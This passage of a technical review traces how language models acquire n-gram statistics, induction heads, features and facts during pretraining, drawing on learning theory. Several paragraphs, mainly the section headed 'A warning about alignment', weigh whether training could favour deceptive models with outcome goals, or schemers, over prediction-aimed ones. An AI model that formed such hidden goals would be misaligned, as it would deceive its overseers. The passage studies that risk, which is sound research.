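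Belrose and colleagues also found the pattern in image classifiers. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) had already shown that these networks first sort images by simple statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the pixels. Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class so that these statistics matched another class, while changing the picture as little as they could. An edited aeroplane might have the average colours of a frog. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network put the edited images in the new class more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Because they changed only the input, this shows that the early network's answers depended on those statistics and weren't merely correlated with them. They also proved that n-gram frequencies are the exact equivalent, for text, of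 means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the same kind, so the image and text experiments test the same hypothesis.

### Networks trained only to count

Natural text contains so many regularities that it is hard to say exactly what a predictor has learned from it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by training very small transformers on sources like the two-token one. Each 100-token training sequence came from a new source, called a Markov chain, with two or three tokens and randomly chosen probabilities of moving from one token to the next. Because these probabilities changed with every sequence, the network could not store them in its weights and had to estimate them from the tokens it had read so far in the sequence.

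The best estimate uses simple counts. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the sequence has moved on from token $i$, let $c_{ij}$ be the number of those moves that went to token $j$, and let $k$ be the number of different tokens. The estimated probability that $j$ comes next after $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

If B has occurred ten times and A came next three times, the estimated probability of A after B is 4/12, or 0.33. A simpler strategy is to ignore token order and count how often each token has occurred.

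Edelman and colleagues compared the network's predictions with both strategies throughout training. The network began by giving every token an equal probability. Its loss then dropped quickly to the level of the simple frequency count and stayed near there for a long time. Then the loss suddenly dropped again, close to the best possible value, and the network's predictions came to match the pair counts. When they made each token depend on the previous two, a slightly bigger network went through four stages: equal probabilities, frequencies, pairs and triples. A one-layer network never got beyond the frequency stage, even with eight times as much training.

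Besides the model's outputs, Edelman and colleagues examined its attention at different points in training. Attention was evenly spread at first. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This is a form of induction head, the mechanism required for the pair estimate.

The networks are tiny, though, and the task is unlike ordinary pretraining. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up study, points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. A language model trains on a finite body of text and can store its statistics in its weights, so it first learns the frequencies in the whole corpus, while the small networks first learn those within one sequence. The similarity in order is suggestive, but the two kinds of learning might come about differently.

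### What a correlation with n-grams can't show

The studies of full language models mostly compare outputs, but any accurate predictor's outputs will correlate with n-gram statistics, however it produces them, as Michaelov and colleagues themselves note. A common word is by definition likely to occur again, and coherent text tends to use words related to those already used. A knowledgeable person guessing the next word would show the same correlations without counting words or sequences.

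That objection has less force against the order in which the correlations peak, because accuracy alone would not make a model resemble a unigram table more at step 100 than at step 100,000. The rise and fall of the correlations, together with Belrose and colleagues' test on generated text, is good evidence that models early in training behave as if they had learned word frequencies and then word pairs.

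It is weaker evidence about how they do it. Chang and colleagues warn that a model could have the same loss on a token at two points in training while using different strategies, such as relying on frequency at one point and on more careful reasoning at the other. In the two-token example, a network that gives A a probability of 0.9 after an A might store all four pair probabilities, or it might get the same probabilities from a rule like "repeat the last token, with a preference for A". To learn which one a network uses, researchers have to look inside it, as Edelman and colleagues did with theirs and as others did when they found bigram circuits in the Pythia models.

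The measurements also don't separate word statistics from knowledge of the world as cleanly as the order premise requires. A predictor that matched five-word statistics perfectly would correctly complete "capital of France is Paris", and a test question about France would count this as knowledge, even though the predictor might have no representation of France as a place. Conversely, the weight of similarity in meaning begins to rise within the first 10 to 100 steps, so topic affects the models' predictions almost as soon as frequency does. This need not involve a world model either, since word vectors come from patterns of co-occurrence. Still, it would be false to say that a network learns no meaning until it has finished learning word counts.

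None of these results shows that a predictor has an objective. A printed table of bigram counts has none, yet it would correlate with bigram statistics better than any network does. At step 200, a Pythia model's outputs would look like a frequency table whether the model had a prediction goal, a proxy goal of producing common words, or no objective, because frequencies are most of what it has learned.

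The results are some evidence against the possibility that a network had formed a proxy goal of matching word frequencies. A network with that goal should have kept predicting by frequency even after learning better ways to predict, but the Pythia models largely stopped within a thousand steps. Later models still give common words somewhat more probability than their context warrants, and Michaelov and colleagues found this even after accounting for five-word sequences. A leftover habit would explain this bias as well as a goal would, and the loss has pushed against the bias throughout training.

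### The same order across seeds and architectures

Changing the seed makes very little difference to any of this. Michaelov and colleagues found that the probabilities from every pair of their eighteen new models correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even when the architectures differed. Chang and colleagues compared five runs that used the same architecture but saw the training text in different orders, and found correlations above 0.95 after step 1,000. Belrose and colleagues found that the seed hardly affected the loss curves. Edelman and colleagues trained ten small networks with different seeds, and all of them went through the same stages, though the sudden drops came at different times.

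Each of Chang and colleagues' runs saw its text in a random order, so no run had simple sentences first and difficult ones later. The stages must therefore come from how the network learns. Chang and colleagues also argue that some abilities depend on earlier ones. The loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly at similar points in all five runs, and since the text was no different at those points, they conclude that the network had to reach a certain state before it could make the change.

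Training runs that agree closely on next-word probabilities can still differ in more complicated behaviour, as the PolyPythias runs did when answering science questions. Chang and colleagues' runs were most alike at the unigram stage, became less alike as they approached the five-word stage, and then slowly converged again. Because the differences appear after the models get past the simplest statistics, early consistency is weak evidence about whether an objective that formed later would be the same in every run.

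Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the main cause of the phases, given how little architecture, size and training text changed them. Perhaps a model that predicts the next word must work through n-grams first, though they leave this open. Edelman and colleagues' small networks are a limited counterexample. When they trained the networks on chains in which both tokens were equally common, so that frequencies carried no information, the networks learned faster and the long frequency stage disappeared, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. In the two-token source, this corresponds to lowering the probability of A after B from 0.3 to 0.1. A model that knows only the frequencies then has a loss of 1.00 bit, the same as one that knows nothing, while a model that knows the pairs has a loss of 0.47. The frequency stage seems to have slowed learning,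 and a network can skip it when frequencies carry no information. That never happens in ordinary English, where "the" is always far more common than "liqueur".

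## Why gradient descent learns simple patterns first

Predictors of different sizes and architectures all learn word frequencies before word pairs, though nothing in the training text requires that order. Two mathematical theories offer explanations. One is an exact solution to the equations of gradient descent for a very simple kind of network, and the other predicts which solutions are most probable for a given amount of data. Both also bear on the persistence premise, since they have implications for whether an early solution limits what a network can learn later.

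### Strong and weak patterns in a linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several tables of weights in turn, with no other operation in between. A single table could do the same job, so the extra layers don't let the network represent anything new. But Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that they do change how it learns.

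Suppose the network learns to list the properties of plants and animals. The distinction between plants and animals affects many properties of every item, so it is a strong pattern in the data. The distinction between a canary and a robin affects a few properties of two items, so it is a weak one. Let $s$ be a pattern's strength, which is the size of the correlation between a combination of inputs and a combination of outputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the pattern passes through a weight $w_1$ and then a weight $w_2$, so the network's own version of the pattern has strength $w_1 w_2$. Gradient descent changes the two weights at these rates:

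$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_1 w_2), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_1 w_2)$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training data, and $\tau$ is larger when gradient descent takes smaller steps. The bracketed term is the remaining error. Each weight's rate of change is this error multiplied by the other weight, so both weights change slowly when they are near zero, even if the error is large.

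If the two weights start out equal, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights, they stay equal. Writing $a$ for $w_1 w_2$ then gives a single equation and its solution, where $a_0$ is the value of $a$ at the start:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. While $a$ is tiny it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $s$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. The time to reach half strength is

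$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With a starting value of 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final strength after $\ln(3999)/8$, or about $1.04\tau$, and a pattern of strength 1 does so after $\ln(999)/2$, or about $3.45\tau$. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached 0.8% of its final strength. The strong pattern goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between $0.76\tau$ and $1.31\tau$, so a plot of the loss would show a steep drop, a long level stretch and then a second, gentler drop.

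The delay comes from having two layers. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be $\tau\, dw/dt = s - w$, and every pattern, strong or weak, would reach half its final strength at $0.69\tau$. Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay. A starting value of 0.0001 would add $0.29\tau$ to the strong pattern's time and $1.15\tau$ to the weak one's.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't interact. Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulated networks with small random initial weights, including one with a nonlinear step between its layers. The formula fitted reasonably well, although competition between the patterns delayed learning somewhat. They caution that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

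In this theory, the network keeps the strong pattern it learns first, because that pattern is really in the data, and later adds the weak one. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution, because every point where the slope is zero, other than the best solution, is a saddle, where some direction still leads downhill. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the patterns, the network ends up with the strongest ones that fit. If a narrow network learned weak patterns first, it would be at a saddle, and a small disturbance would be enough for stronger patterns to start displacing them. What the network finally learns therefore depends on the strength of the patterns, not the order in which it learns them.

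### From one plateau to the next

Real networks are nonlinear, but many also alternate between plateaus and sudden improvement. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) traces this behaviour to a mechanism shared by several kinds of network, including simplified attention. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few units (neurons, attention heads or their equivalent in other architectures).

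A wide network can behave like a narrow one. If two neurons have identical weights, gradient descent updates them identically, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. A solution that a one-neuron network could reach therefore also exists in wider networks, usually as a saddle. When training is stepwise, the network approaches one of these saddles, slows down, and leaves with one or a few additional effective neurons.

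The units develop at different speeds in linear networks because some patterns in the data are stronger than others, and in a simplified form of attention because the heads start from different weights. For example, suppose each head's weight $v$ grows according to $dv/dt = v^2$. A head that starts from 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when a head that starts from 0.01 has reached only 0.0196. The random seed therefore determines which head develops first, but this need not affect what the network computes, because the heads are interchangeable. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting weights are then closer together.

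*Focus and Dilution* (2026) gives another reason why transformers might first learn predictions that ignore context. In the attention model it analyses, the weights outside the attention block grow into a single-pattern structure during the first stage. The attention weights stay near their tiny starting values because their gradient is zero until the other weights have grown. At that point the network can't yet use the order or identity of earlier tokens very well. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result, that the best route away from near-zero weights in these networks makes one direction dominate in the deeper layers.

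A model can keep changing internally while its loss is level. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers slowly improve their attention patterns during a plateau, before the loss drops, and that directly altering the attention changes how long the plateau lasts. Their networks also tended to repeat tokens during the plateau, as did Pythia early in pretraining. That fits the rows of commas that Chang and colleagues' model produced after 100 steps.

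Large random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and some nonlinear networks probably don't pass from saddle to saddle at all. Zhang and colleagues analyse learning over time only for two-layer networks, though their simulations of deeper ones often show the same steps. It is still unclear which layers of a full transformer would take on the extra units. If the mechanism does hold there, an early simple solution slows training for a while but doesn't normally stop it. That solution could survive to the end only if training stopped during a plateau.

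### A different optimizer, a different order

The strongest-first order also depends on the rule that updates the weights. Muon, a variant of gradient descent that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, makes updates equally large in every direction in which a layer is changing. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon in linear networks. All the patterns grow at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. A pattern of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so a pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long as one of strength 1, whereas ordinary gradient descent learns the stronger one first. This reversal is a good reason to check whether predictors trained with Muon still learn unigrams before bigrams.

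The same work has the best evidence here that the order of learning can affect the final network. In one experiment, a linear network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations, and networks trained with ordinary gradient descent and with simplified Muon both reached a perfect training loss. The gradient descent network learned a shared representation of the numbers and also gave the right answers for the other 35 combinations. The Muon network memorised the 14 combinations and failed on the rest.

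In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. A classifier could therefore read either the digit or the pixel, much as the agent in the mazes could aim for the door or for anything red. On test images where the two cues conflicted, the classifier trained with ordinary gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. But neither optimizer is safer in general. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and ordinary gradient descent did worse than Muon at learning to read the digits.

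These results don't contradict the linear theory, in which the order has no effect on the endpoint, because that theory covers a single task that the data fully determine. In the translation task, the training data leave 35 combinations open, and in the digit task they leave open which cue to use. The loss doesn't settle these choices, so they can depend on the path training takes. The same may be true of a predictor's objective, to the extent that a prediction goal and an outcome goal lead to the same predictions on all of the training text.

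### Trading accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains the preference for simple solutions without following gradient descent at all. It uses Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises it as data arrive. The question is how much probability ends up in the neighbourhood of each solution. For a solution with average loss $L$ and complexity $\lambda$, after $n$ samples of data, the cost (or free energy) is approximately

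$$F_n = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

A lower cost means a higher probability, and the difference between two solutions' costs is the logarithm of the odds between them.

The first term is the total loss on the data. The second comes from the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, these settings span a range of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum, so the range is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. After $n$ samples, only settings within about $1/n$ of the best loss remain plausible. They fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm, $\lambda \ln n$, is the second term. The coefficient is low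 when the weights can vary in many ways without affecting the loss, so in that sense it measures how many weights the solution effectively uses.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a $\lambda$ of 60.

| Samples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,453 |
| 54,500 | 27,359 | 27,359 |
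| 1,000,000 | 500,138 | 490,829 |

The favored solution switches from the simple one to the complex one where $0.01n = 50 \ln n$, which is near $n = 54{,}500$. The complex solution is more accurate in every row of the table, but with little data the advantage is too small to make up for its complexity. The odds change abruptly, from roughly 9,000 to 1 for the simple solution to 9,000 to 1 against it within about 2,000 samples around the crossing point.

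Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as data compression. A learner must describe both its rule and whatever the rule fails to predict, so a complex rule shortens the total description only when there is enough data. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

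The Bayesian formula does not depend on training history. At a million samples it ranks the complex solution above the simple one, whether or not the simple one was ahead earlier. The theory therefore supports the premise that simple solutions come first but, taken literally, counts against the claim that they persist. Unlike Bayesian inference, though, gradient descent has to move from one solution to the other through intermediate weights, and it may not get there.

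*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on such a transition. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next output in sequences of up to 16 examples, each pairing eight input numbers with an output. The hidden rule relating inputs to outputs came from a fixed list, whose length they varied. A network could either use a general method that works for any rule or memorise the list and work out which rule was in use. Memorising always gives a lower loss, but a longer list makes it more complex and reduces its advantage.

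With lists of intermediate length, such as 64 rules, the networks first approached the general method and later moved to memorising, as the formula would suggest. With 362 rules or more, they settled on the general method and kept it. The Bayesian theory implies that they should eventually have switched to memorising, however long the list. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why they didn't, but suggest that the networks may have been too small, trained too briefly, or become less able to change, or that training may differ from Bayesian inference here. So an early solution can outlast a better alternative, at least when the alternative's advantage is small.

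### Finding stages in small transformers

If a network moves from simple to complex solutions, estimates of $\lambda$ taken throughout training should show it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tests this on a two-layer language model with about three million weights. To estimate $\lambda$ at a checkpoint, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues moved copies of the weights randomly around it, with a pull towards the checkpoint and towards low loss, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates a flat region and a low $\lambda$.

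They plotted the estimates and divided training wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They looked for matching changes in the network only after making these divisions.

| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Its predictions come close to bigram statistics |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use token positions |
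| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some first-layer attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The sequence agrees with the n-gram phases in the larger models, but the method identified the boundaries without reference to n-grams. A second transformer, trained on a regression task, first learned to make the best prediction possible without using the earlier examples, then learned to use them. Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

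In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to pass information to each other between steps 900 and 6,500, before the attention patterns or the outputs showed any sign of the circuit. This early learning made the later circuit possible, but it isn't evidence that early learning prevented the network from learning something else.

$\lambda$ fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in the regression model late in training, as many weights in one component went to zero. An account in which training always moves towards greater complexity doesn't explain these stages. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering $\lambda$ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they call a full explanation an open problem. These stages matter for persistence because they mean that training can simplify or dismantle what it built earlier.

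The estimates are also approximate, because the theory defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The study compared the timing of two kinds of change and did not establish that either causes the other. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025), drops "drives" from the title and calls the evidence suggestive. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2025) later estimated $\lambda$ for individual attention heads and used it to follow how they take on different roles.

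### A warning about alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, uses the formula to warn that training can favour a simple shortcut over a more complex aligned solution. Suppose developers specify good behaviour so carefully that the aligned model has the lowest possible loss, but a simpler model follows a shortcut that satisfies the specification on most training inputs. In the worked example, the aligned model would have a loss of 0.49 and the shortcut a loss of 0.50. With fewer than about 54,500 samples, the shortcut is more probable even though the data specify the right answer perfectly. The warning assumes that more training affects a network much as more data affects a Bayesian learner, which Carroll and colleagues' experiments only partly support.

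A Pythia pretraining run uses about 300 billion tokens. If each counted as an independent sample, which overstates the amount of data, a shortcut whose $\lambda$ was 50 lower than that of a more accurate solution would remain favored only if its loss were higher by less than about 0.000000004. With 10,000 samples, as in a small round of later training, its loss could be higher by up to 0.046. On this account, a proxy goal that noticeably reduces accuracy, such as producing grammatical text, should not last through pretraining. Shortcuts are a greater concern in later training on small datasets.

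When two solutions have exactly the same loss, however, the formula favours the one with the lower $\lambda$ at every amount of data, and the preference grows as data accumulate. A model with a prediction goal and a deceptive model with an outcome goal might be such a pair. But $\lambda$ measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, and nobody has shown that a goal that takes few words to describe also has a low $\lambda$. We therefore can't use ease of specification, as Hubinger and colleagues' complexity argument does, to conclude that the prediction goal wins. The extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects of schemers might raise their $\lambda$, but nobody has measured it in such networks.

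Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that are really in the data. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference help with many different aims, so text about people and organisations contains many examples of both. A large network might learn this pattern as a deep regularity of the world, as it learns grammar. For a predictor, that would be knowledge about the people who write the text, but the formula does not distinguish such knowledge from an aim of the network's own.

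Neither theory has a term for an objective. The quantities in the linear network are the strength of a pattern and the strength of the network's version of it, and those in singular learning theory are loss, complexity and the amount of data. A new objective would affect these quantities only if the circuits behind it changed the network's predictions or used noticeably more weights. Hoogland and colleagues expect their method to detect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, so a small circuit could easily begin selecting outputs by a new criterion without visibly changing the curve.

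## When world models and internal optimisation appear

A network might acquire a new goal without any visible change in its loss, so researchers have to look for the parts that an outcome goal would need. According to the prerequisite premise, one of these is a world model. The later a usable world model appears in pretraining, the longer the network can only have an objective about text. Most of the available evidence on timing comes from the Pythia models, in which step 1,000 falls after about two billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run.

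### Grammar and broad classes of words

Researchers often look for a concept inside a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each token). In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for twelve properties at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Five properties were n-gram statistics, four were grammatical, and three concerned meaning: whether a token belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation, and which broad class a noun or a verb falls into. Because a probe can succeed by memorising a label for each word, they trained a second probe on random labels and counted only how much better the first one did.

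They also measured how much the loss depended on the directions in the activations that a probe reads. Suppose the activations have $d$ dimensions and the probe reads $k$ of them. Let $\pi$ be the share of the loss gradient (strictly, of its squared length) that lies along those directions. Random directions would capture $k/d$ of it on average, so they calculated

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

A probe that reads eight of 1,024 dimensions would capture 0.8% by chance. If it captured 6.25%, eight times as much, it would score 3. The score of the random-label probe was then subtracted.

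In the billion-parameter model, the result for the grammatical and meaning properties mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. The first peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Gradient descent was therefore already shaping broad classes of words while the models' outputs still resembled tables of word and pair counts. This fits the early influence of similarity in meaning that Michaelov and colleagues found. But recognising "Lyon" as part of a place name requires much less than representing Lyon as a city in France with a river and a railway station.

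Wang and colleagues found the same order when they compared how much the loss depended on subject-verb agreement with the models' scores on grammar tests. Knowledge therefore tends to start forming before tests of outputs detect it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed subject-verb agreement further. They gave Pythia-1B pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. It favoured the grammatical sentence about half the time after 128 million tokens of training, which is chance, and more than 90% of the time after four billion. It learned irregular plurals such as "women" before it could ignore a distracting clause between the subject and the verb.

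They also trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so that researchers can follow a feature through training. They estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb. Some features that responded to fragments of words, such as the "ans" in "vans", mattered at one and four billion tokens but much less at the end of training. One feature that responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students", mattered most at four billion. The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so a model's knowledge can keep developing while its test score stays flat.

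### Induction heads

An induction head depends on an attention head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next one. In the "Mrs Plimsworth" example, the earlier head records at "Plimsworth" that "Mrs" came before it, and the induction head uses that record when "Mrs" appears again.

The method works for nonsense as well as names, so it doesn't require knowledge of the world. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) detected these heads by giving models the same random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more probable.

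Olsson and colleagues compared the formation of induction heads with in-context learning across 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same window, which the researchers put at perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, developed neither induction heads nor this rise in in-context learning.

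The researchers then changed the architecture so that a single layer could take account of each token's predecessor. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers could not run the removal experiment on them and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. Perhaps those models learned at that time to combine layers in general, which produced both the induction heads and other ways of using context.

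Published dates for induction heads range from 64 million to three billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this range by the way developers divide up the text. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the heads start to form after about this many steps:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

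For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 2,800 steps but only 46 million tokens. Neither steps nor tokens are therefore reliable for comparing timing across training runs. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models from 50 million to seven billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

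In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, induction heads formed in fewer training steps when sequences were longer, and did not form within a billion tokens when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the opposite in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task, where the time needed grew with the square of the sequence length. The results may differ because longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated word pairs to learn from.

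Other work has narrowed the role attributed to induction heads. In a synthetic task described in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. By then, cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had contributed directly earlier in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that, in twelve language models, learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on other heads, which compute a compact representation of the task. Many of these start as induction heads, so learning induction may help a network to learn the later mechanism.

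Hubinger and colleagues note that anyone who thinks a language model is a loose collection of heuristics has to include mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads. An induction head is still far from an objective, though. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". The loss on "Potter" rose when induction heads formed, because the model now predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head applies its rule whether or not the rule helps at that token, and only the rest of the network can correct for it.

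### Fitting a small model to the context

A network could do more with its context than copy from it. Suppose a sequence consists of pairs, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, and a hidden rule $y = w \cdot x$ connects them. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store it and has to work out $w$ from the pairs it has read. One way is gradient descent on the squared error over those pairs:

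$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention layer can calculate this sum. It compares the current token with each earlier one to get $x_i \cdot x$, then uses the results to weight the values $y_i$ that it retrieves. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for an input of 3 is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correct because each output is twice its input. The network's own weights don't change. It fits a much smaller model, the single number $w$, which exists only in its activations while it processes the sequence. Further layers could take further steps.

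A deep transformer that worked like this would contain something close to an optimizer in the strict sense, because successive layers would reduce a criterion, the error on the pairs so far. The description fits a network that takes many steps better than one that takes a single step, because a single step looks more like a formula than a search.

The criterion is much narrower than a prediction goal, which covers the next token of any text. The small model only has to match pairs already in the sequence, and it helps only when a simple rule connects them. If one output in twenty were a misprint, a network that aimed at accurate prediction would leave some probability for misprints, but the fitting circuit would return the rule's value every time. The criterion isn't an outcome goal either, because nothing in the formula represents anything outside the sequence, and the fitted number disappears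 when the sequence ends.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a network could optimise something while in use, without any change to its weights, and that in-context learning would be an obvious way to do this, but they didn't claim that language models already do it. Hoogland and colleagues' small regression transformer, trained on sequences of example pairs, did learn to use the examples. Using them accurately doesn't show that a network runs gradient descent internally, because other methods give the same answers. None of these studies shows when a predictor of ordinary text acquires a fitting procedure. In-context learning as a whole first appears in the induction-head window, and some small networks later lose it.

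If fitting procedures do develop early, the first optimisation inside a predictor concerns patterns in its input text. That agrees with the early-fixing argument about the type of aim. It doesn't support the claim that the aim belongs to the whole network or prevents another from forming, because a circuit for fitting straight lines can coexist with any objective.

### From features to facts

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to track features across 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features, which respond to particular tokens, already existed in the random starting weights. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, the directions that represent features changed so much that the new ones were nearly at right angles to the old. After that, the directions shifted more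 gradually, and most features persisted once formed.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features for repeated patterns and for the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The repeated-pattern features appeared well after the point in training that Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives for induction heads, probably because the two methods measure different things. The general copying mechanism can form early, and the network can keep adding features for repetitions that are useful to detect.

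Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate 100 features for complexity. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The feature labels also need careful interpretation. One late feature that they describe as awareness of temporal relationships responds to phrases like "is then directly", which falls short of representing when events happened.

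Facts about individuals are a better test of a world model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a home city, and no fact followed from any other. They tested the model on new wordings, so it could not succeed by recalling a sentence. A model can learn how common each answer is without learning anything about individuals. If the people had attended 100 universities in equal numbers, for example, such a model's average loss on the choice of university would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and would fall lower only if the model learned about individuals.

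The transformer reached this no-knowledge level quickly, stayed there for a long time, and then began to learn where each person had studied. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network built the attention circuits that recall requires. One circuit gathers the parts of a name at its last token, where later layers can look up the person's facts. Another passes on the fact needed to complete the sentence.

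To test whether the missing circuits caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models that had to use an earlier model's attention patterns from different points in its training. New models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, apparently because the earlier model had learned to attend to words like "is a native of", which indicate the kind of answer, and to neglect the name. The early solution therefore delayed learning about individuals but did not prevent it.

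These experiments used artificial text, so they can't show when the same learning happens in ordinary pretraining. When a few people appeared in the text much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned about the rare people more slowly. Web text mentions Napoleon far more often than most people, so a language model probably learns some famous facts early and obscure ones throughout pretraining.

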